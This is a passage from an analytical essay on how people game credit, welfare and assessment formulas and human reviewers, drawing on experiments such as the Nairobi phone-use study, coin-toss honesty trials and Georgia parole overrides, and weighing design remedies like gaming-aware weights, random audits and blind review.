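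Hardt and colleagues' model predicts that a proxy becomes useless once anyone can change it without effort or expense, and the argument applies to human judges as well as formulas. Employers on Freelancer.com were people reading prose, and they could no longer rely on the proxy any more than a computer could have. The same could happen to college essays, which Galdin and Silbert also mention, and to any personal statement that an official reads to judge how much effort the writer made.

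### Facing a person or a machine

The studies discussed so far cover only human judges. A few experiments compare how people behave towards a person and towards a machine, and their results are more favourable to the case for human contact.

In *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche 2018), students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the results, which nobody could check. They earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each win they reported. Some reported to a person by voice call or text chat, and others to a recorded voice or an online form. An honest group should win about half of its tosses, so the excess over half shows how much people cheated. The table gives the estimated share of losing tosses that students reported as wins. The figures for the voice call and the online form come from the study, and those for the text chat and the recorded voice are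 calculated here in the same way.

| How people reported | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call to a person | 54% | 8% |
| Text chat with a person | 56% | 12% |
| Call answered by a recorded voice | 60% | 20% |
| Online form | 62% | 23% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as on a call to a person. They were also almost three times as likely to report eight or more wins to a machine, which suggests that they cared about looking suspicious to another person. In a second experiment, participants could choose between a call and a form. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had reported in an earlier round, so people who cheat seem to seek out machines. Two earlier studies by other researchers found no significant difference in cheating between phone and computer, but they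 varied both the medium and the presence of a person at once.

This is weaker support for human judges than it looks, because the person on the call wasn't judging anything. She asked no questions and paid whatever the caller claimed. A lender could get the same benefit by having someone take down applicants' details over the phone and then letting a formula decide. It would have to watch the staff, given what the loan officers at the European bank did with their entries. The effect also has limits, since households in Indonesia seem to have hidden their televisions from a human interviewer.

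*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) tests how much people cheat when they risk getting caught. When participants knew exactly how the checks worked, they cheated about as much with a human auditor as with a machine. When the rules for the checks were vague, they cheated more with a machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim as much as they could. An agency that automates its checks may therefore do better to explain how they work, even if it keeps the weights of its risk score secret.

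People also present themselves differently to an AI than to a person. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Most participants made, or imagined making, an application that either an AI or a person would assess. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive because they thought, without having been told, that an AI would value that.

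In one of the studies, people rated how analytical they were in their approach to tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 5.42 among people who expected no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. Applicants adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. If an employer had required a score of at least 6, 27% of participants would have passed only when they thought an AI was assessing them. Telling applicants that a person would make the final decision after an AI had screened them reduced the effect but did not remove it.

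The comparison mainly covers analytical thinking, a trait that people associate with computers. An applicant who expects a human interviewer may instead exaggerate her warmth, which a study of that trait wouldn't detect. The effect also came from participants' guesses about what an algorithm looks for. When researchers asked them to write down why it might look for the opposite, participants described themselves much as they would to a person.

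### How far a trick spreads

Human judges do keep the advantage that Bambauer and Zarsky noted, that a trick may work on only one of them.

Suppose 2,000 bad risks apply to a bank for loans each year, and a formula decides who gets one. If one of them discovers how to pass the formula and posts the method online, all 2,000 could use it with almost no extra effort. Now suppose that 50 loan officers decide instead, with 40 bad risks each. Someone who bribes an officer can help at most those 40, and to help the rest she has to bribe the other 49 officers. Each time, she also risks approaching an honest officer who reports her.

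This is the best argument for the premise that judges are harder to game, but it assumes that officers have different weaknesses, and many weaknesses are common to almost everyone. Officers who go by people's manner will believe about 53% of liars, if Bond and DePaulo's average applies to them. That would let about 1,060 of the 2,000 bad risks through in the first year, before anyone had discovered or shared a trick. A lying applicant who fails with one officer can also try another. If the officers' judgments are independent, she has about a 90% chance of convincing at least one of three. Under a fixed formula, reapplying with the same record would give the same result.

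The AI writing tool on Freelancer.com worked on thousands of employers at once, and applicants didn't have to learn anything about the employer they were writing to. Tools like this give human judges the same vulnerability to gaming that Bambauer and Zarsky saw in formulas. An employer's taste in cover letters may be unusual, but a tool that reads the advertisement and writes a suitable reply can cater to most tastes.

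Few organisations spread their decisions as thinly as the bank in the example, either. Each inspector at Toamasina oversaw 1.3% of Madagascar's tax revenue, and brokers dealt with the same small group every week, so a corrupt arrangement could pay off hundreds of times. Having to repeat a trick protects an organisation most when many officials each handle a few cases, applicants can't choose among them, and the two sides rarely meet again. A parole board, a small-town tax office and a supervisor assigned to a single large bank all fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

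Gaming is also easier to stop when it is widespread. When thousands of people use the same trick on a formula, they leave a pattern in the records, like the 45,000 Colombians who all scored 31 on one day, and a single revision can close the loophole everywhere. A bribed official's approvals look like ordinary judgments. Chalendard and colleagues could find the scheme at Toamasina only because the rules required random assignment, so they could calculate how often each broker and inspector should have met. In an office where managers assign cases as they see fit, investigators have no such baseline. The customs service punished inspectors and suspended the head of its IT department, but the scheme was running again within months.

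## Scores built to withstand gaming, and the place of a human reviewer

The last premise to test in the argument for discretion is that only handing the decision to a person can repair a score that people game. Secrecy, lotteries and deliberately cautious weights can each help under some conditions. A lender can also redesign the formula by dropping proxies that are easy to change, preferring proxies that cause the outcome, retraining the formula on new data, or predicting how people will respond and setting the weights accordingly.

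### Choosing proxies that are harder to change

The simplest remedy is to drop the proxy. If applicants gain five points by using a new card for groceries, the lender can stop counting card payments, and applicants will have no reason to use the card for the points. But the lender also loses information about applicants who weren't gaming the score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, object that this approach treats every proxy as either impossible or trivial to change, when changing most of them takes some effort or money.

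According to *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026), health care organisations often leave out of their formulas facts that seem easy to manipulate, then shrink the weights on the remaining facts using a standard technique called regularisation. Kaur and colleagues find that it is generally not best to exclude facts one by one just because they can be manipulated, and that a designer should choose which facts to include and how much to shrink their weights together. An easily changed fact may deserve a small weight if nothing else carries the same information. For example, if Medicare's formula ignored a diagnosis that doctors can easily exaggerate, private plans would stop upcoding it. But they would also be paid nothing extra for patients who really had the illness, so they would have a reason to avoid those patients.

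A designer can instead look for facts that cause the outcome. If heavy debts cause people to default, an applicant who pays off her debts to raise her score also becomes a safer borrower. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) sets out the general reasoning, although its subject is privacy. The relationship between an outcome and its causes stays the same when somebody alters the inputs, while other correlations can shift. For instance, a model that predicts a disease from its symptoms will fail once patients take something that hides them.

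This protection depends on the designer identifying and recording all the causes correctly. It also applies only when people's circumstances actually change. When loan officers at the European bank entered lower debts, their customers became no less likely to default, even if debt does cause default.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight point out in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) that using only causes can also make predictions worse. Many useful proxies, including a history of punctual payments, may reveal a person's habits without causing the outcome. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model for intensive-care patients did better with all the available variables than with the causes alone, even on data that differed from its training data. The patients weren't gaming the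 model, though, so the comparison measures the accuracy lost by using only causes, not the benefit of doing so when people do game.

### Measuring what it costs to change a phone record

A designer who keeps the easily changed proxies has to work out how much weight to give them once people respond to them. Björkegren and colleagues tested a way to do this in a Nairobi experiment modelled on apps that offer small loans based on how applicants use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. Gaming was already a problem for these lenders. One fraudster studied a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

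Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants instead. They recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used the phone, such as the number of calls and texts. In some weeks a participant's pay did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could see how people behaved when they had no reason to game anything. They also used a survey to collect facts such as participants' income.

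In other weeks the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The more people changed a behaviour for a given reward, the lower its manipulation cost. Texts were the easiest to change, and a given reward per action changed the number of texts sent by about 14 times as much as the number of calls made. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complicated patterns, such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day, were harder still.

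People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour to game the score. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability could change a behaviour about twice as easily as someone at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier, but survey answers did not account for most of the differences.

The researchers assumed that people respond to a formula as follows:

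change in behaviour = gaming ability × weight in the formula ÷ manipulation cost

A standard formula for guessing income took 0.395 cents off a person's payment for each text sent. Texts had a manipulation cost of 0.035, so the equation predicts that someone with a gaming ability of 1 will send about 11 fewer texts a week. The same formula added 0.625 cents for each call, but calls had a manipulation cost of 0.48, so the equation predicts only 1.3 extra calls.

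To build a gaming-aware formula, a computer uses this equation to predict how everyone in the data would respond to a given set of weights, allowing for unexplained differences in gaming ability. It then calculates how far the resulting payments would be from the right ones and searches for the weights that minimize this error. A standard method instead looks for the weights that fit best when nobody responds. The gaming-aware formula therefore applies the idea of a committed weight to several proxies at once, using costs the researchers had measured.

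The table shows the two formulas for income. Each also included a fixed payment of about $3.

| Behaviour during the week | Manipulation cost | Standard formula, cents per action | Gaming-aware formula, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

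The gaming-aware formula kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

### What happened when people could read the formula

In the last stage, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if the app classified them as members of a particular group, such as high earners or people who had scored well on an intelligence test. The researchers randomly decided which group each person had to resemble, which formula the app would use, and whether the person could see the formula. Those who could see it got a description in plain words and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different amounts of calling and texting. The others knew only the group and the reward.

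The next table shows how far payments typically were, across all the groups, from what they would have been if the app had known the truth about each person. The measure gives extra weight to large errors.

| | Standard formula | Gaming-aware formula |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could not see the formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Participants could see the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. A decision-maker who switched from the hidden standard formula to a disclosed gaming-aware one would have seen error rise by only 9.3%. (The 2023 version of the paper gave these figures as 17% and 6%.) The gaming-aware formula's own error rose by about 11% when it was disclosed. Among people who could see the formula, the gaming-aware version's error was 11% smaller than the standard version's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone,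 the difference was 5%, too small to distinguish from chance.

People who couldn't see the formula were poor at guessing it. When they had to resemble high earners, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, though none of these changes was statistically significant. Across all the groups, 61% of the estimated changes went in the wrong direction when people couldn't see the formula, while 75% went in the right direction when they could.

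The gaming-aware formula's advantage may be larger here than it would be for a typical prediction, because the researchers chose the groups partly because the two formulas differed enough to compare. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the study's online appendix, repeats the comparison without participants whom the app had earlier paid to change the behaviours in the formula. The gaming-aware formula still did better when people could see it, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. However, the standard formula did no worse in this sample when disclosed than when hidden, although the estimate for the hidden formula is very imprecise. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for the gaming-aware formula's advantage than for exactly how much disclosure increases the standard formula's error.

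The model overestimated how badly people would game the standard formula, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. For the gaming-aware formula, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works mainly by avoiding weights that lead to heavy gaming, so a designer may not need precise estimates of manipulation costs.

A survey could provide rough estimates. The researchers asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how much Kenyans would change various behaviours if someone paid them to. The guesses correlated only modestly (0.30) with the measured costs. In simulations, a formula based on the guesses still achieved about four fifths of the possible gain when predicting income, but none when predicting intelligence.

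The stakes in Nairobi were small, and each offer lasted less than a week, which gave people little time to find better tricks or work out a hidden formula. A bank facing a stress test has much more money at stake and years to prepare. Phone use also only weakly predicted the traits the app had to estimate, explaining about 3% of the variation in income. Nobody can become a high earner in a week, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would also discourage improvement.

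The experiment's results count against the claim that only human discretion can fix a score that people game. Although participants could see every weight in the gaming-aware formula, its error was less than 10% higher than that of a standard formula whose weights were hidden. The experiment had no human judges, so it didn't test whether an interviewer would have estimated incomes more accurately, or how many participants would have fooled one.

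### Dropping proxies and retraining on the same data

The Kenyan data also allow a comparison with simpler remedies. Björkegren and colleagues built formulas limited to the half of behaviours that were hardest to change, or to the hardest quarter, then used their model to predict each formula's error before and after people responded to it.

| Formula | Income, nobody responds | Income, people respond | Intelligence, nobody responds | Intelligence, people respond |
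|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.572 | $3.876 | $4.972 | $4.988 |
| Hardest half of behaviours | $3.602 | $3.602 | $4.991 | $4.991 |
| Hardest quarter of behaviours | $3.615 | $3.615 | $4.999 | $4.999 |
| Gaming-aware | $3.584 | $3.591 | $4.973 | $4.975 |

For income, dropping the half of behaviours that were easier to change achieved about 96% of the improvement that the gaming-aware formula offered. For intelligence, gaming did so little damage that dropping those behaviours made the formula slightly worse than the original. A lender that already knows gaming is a serious problem may therefore get most of the benefit from the simpler method. But the researchers chose what to drop by measuring how hard each behaviour was to change, and a lender without such measurements could easily keep the wrong ones. The phone's average battery level, for example, was one of the best predictors in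 Kenya and also one of the easiest to change.

Retraining doesn't require estimating how hard it is for people to manipulate the proxies. In the earlier example with a single proxy, it soon settled at a fixed point, but with several proxies it may never settle. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a formula with three proxies. The most predictive proxy was also the easiest to change, and half of the people could game the formula ten times as easily as the rest. They chose these numbers to make gaming severe. The first formula put most of its weight on the easy proxy, and people's responses ruined the formula's predictions. The second gave that proxy almost no weight, so people stopped changing it and it became predictive again in the new data. The third formula therefore gave it as much weight as the first had, and the cycle continued.

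The formulas' losses alternated between roughly 4,200 and 1,500 in the early rounds, compared with about 7 for a gaming-aware formula. Each new formula fitted the latest data very well, with a loss of 2 or less, so the lender would have had no warning before using it. When the researchers instead refitted the formula to all the data collected so far, the loss fell to about 10 by the third formula and eventually settled at 7.2.

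In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, retraining on only the latest data came close to the gaming-aware formula after about four rounds, then began to do worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained formula eventually did worse than it had before any retraining. A lender that needs a year to see who defaults would take at least four years to complete four rounds, and would have no obvious sign of when to stop.

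### What a reviewer can check

A formula can only use the entries it receives, however well a designer sets the weights. The app in Kenya recorded phone use directly, but most lenders and welfare agencies rely on people to enter the data. A reviewer can compare a stated income with a payslip, or visit a house to see whether it matches the form. These checks need little of the wider judgment that supporters of discretion have in mind, and the reviewer doesn't have to decide who gets the loan.

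Random checks are especially effective against intermediaries. Suppose a bank thoroughly checks a random 10% of its files. An applicant who submits one false entry has a 90% chance of avoiding a check, but a loan officer who falsifies 20 files has only a 12% chance that the bank will check none of them. The bank would need heavy penalties to deter the applicant, while the officer faces a serious risk of losing her job even at this rate. Since officials and loan officers did much of the gaming that researchers have traced, random checks may deter more of it than one would expect from the odds for a single applicant.

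Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a finding by Niehaus and colleagues that adding more signs of poverty to a formula can worsen the targeting of welfare when officials are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. A long formula may confuse applicants who want to game it while giving dishonest staff more entries to alter. In Dakar, where officials made honest mistakes, the most accurate formula used none of their inputs.

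Reviewers can also look for drift, a gradual change in what a given score implies about a person. Suppose a lender expects 10% of the people just above its cutoff to be bad risks. It picks 200 of them at random, and its reviewers phone their employers and check their bank statements. The reviewers judge 36 of them, or 18%, to be bad risks. Chance would rarely move the figure by more than about four percentage points, so it is an unlikely explanation, and the lender is warned of drift months before the first defaults.

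This works even if the reviewers are wrong about some applicants. If they make the same kinds of mistake each year, a rise in the number of bad risks they find still means something has changed. They can also help explain the change. Many new cards opened just before people applied would suggest gaming, while many recent job losses would point to the economy. But the sample has to be random, because records that cover mainly suspicious cases, like those of Senegal's tax authority, can't show how common evasion is among the rest.

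A lender might also let its formula decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) models a decision-maker that publishes its rule and can abstain from deciding some cases, and finds that the decision-maker tends to abstain more often when people respond strategically. For a lender, this would mean referring more of the applicants clustered at the cutoff. But a referral helps only if the reviewer has better evidence than the score. In the earlier example, an officer who judged applicants by manner alone did worse than the lender would have done by approving the whole cluster. The more cases a lender refers, the more it relies on discretion, and the more chances applicants have to persuade an officer.

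### Judging a case before seeing the score

A reviewer is most useful as a check on gaming when she forms her own opinion before seeing the score. Suppose 100 bad risks have gamed their way to high scores, and a reviewer who studied their files without seeing the scores would recognise 60 of them. If she sees the scores first and accepts half of them without really checking the files, she will recognise only 30. Her decisions will also agree with the formula more often, and a manager could easily mistake that agreement for evidence that the formula is working, when the reviewer is partly repeating it.

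Some experimental evidence supports this concern. People watched videos of strangers and predicted whether they would cooperate, sometimes with a warning or reassurance from an algorithm. They relied on the algorithm significantly more when they saw its message before the video than after. Relying on an algorithm isn't a mistake in itself. The child welfare supervisors in Northampton County did better with a risk score than without one. Relying on a score is most dangerous when people have gamed it, because the reviewer then trusts it most in the cases where she most needs to question it.

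A lender can get some of both benefits by having the reviewer record an opinion before she sees the score, then letting her revise it afterward. The lender should keep both opinions, because the first shows what she learned from the file and the difference between them shows how far the score influenced her.

Essay marking uses a similar arrangement. The GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, has paired a trained reader with a marking program called e-rater. If their marks are close, the essay gets the average. Otherwise, a second person reads it, and the essay gets the average of the two human marks. An essay that fools the program is therefore likely to reach a second reader, unless it also fools the first.

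In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers and colleagues told writing experts in detail how an early version of the essay-scoring program worked, then asked them to try to fool it. The experts were better at getting marks that were too high than too low, and the researchers warned against relying on the program alone for important tests. They identified its mistakes by comparing its marks with those of two human readers, so they couldn't detect essays that fooled the readers too.

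Having someone read every file is expensive. A lender could instead have reviewers read a random sample, and use the cases where they disagree with the score to decide where the formula needs work. The lender would then learn about new tricks without giving reviewers any power over individual loans.

### The power to override

Many organisations go further and let reviewers overrule the score. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied parole officers in Georgia. Powell worked for the agency that employed the officers. A formula rated people released on parole from 2013 to 2015 on a scale from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision. Officers could choose a stricter or more lenient level. In 8,352 cases near the cutoffs between levels, they followed the formula 74% of the time, chose stricter supervision 15% of the time and chose more lenient supervision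 11% of the time.

Within three years, police had rearrested 62% of the people whose officers followed the formula, 55% of those supervised more strictly than it recommended, and 63% of those supervised more leniently. These groups may have differed from the start, so Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to parolees to estimate the effect of an override. They found that stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while lenient ones had no significant effect.

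This doesn't prove that officers were better than the formula at spotting dangerous people, because a stricter override also brings closer supervision, which might have reduced reoffending even among parolees picked at random. The finding on lenient overrides is more encouraging. It suggests officers could reduce supervision for some people without much harm, though a small increase in reoffending could have gone undetected.

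Officers may not have been using much evidence from outside the formula either. When they overrode it to impose stricter supervision, the parolees had an average of 1.32 past arrests for violence, compared with 0.92 when officers followed the formula, and had spent longer in prison. The formula already counted both facts, so officers may partly have been giving them more weight, which a revised formula could also do. Black parolees made up 65% of those who got stricter supervision and 57% of those for whom officers followed the formula. An agency that allows overrides would need to check whether differences in parolees' records explain that gap.

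When a reviewer can override a score, people can try to persuade the reviewer. Suppose a formula refuses 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 are good borrowers and 800 are bad risks. A loan officer can then approve anyone whose explanation she believes, and she detects lies as well as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's analysis. If the good borrowers tell the truth and the bad risks lie, she will approve 122 good borrowers and 424 bad risks. The override, though meant as a safeguard, would then cause a formula that had withstood gaming to fail.

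A lender could reduce this danger by letting reviewers refuse applicants who pass the score but not approve those who fail it. Charm would then not help anyone below the cutoff. But good borrowers whom the formula misjudged could not appeal, and a reviewer with a grudge could still turn away people who had qualified.

The lender could instead allow approvals only when the reviewer records a specific fact that the formula missed and a second reviewer, chosen at random, confirms it. Meehl's man with the broken leg would pass this test because the second reviewer could check the X-ray, but an officer's feeling that an applicant is honest would not. The records would also show which officers approve unusually many people, and if the same kind of fact kept turning up, the lender could add it to the formula.
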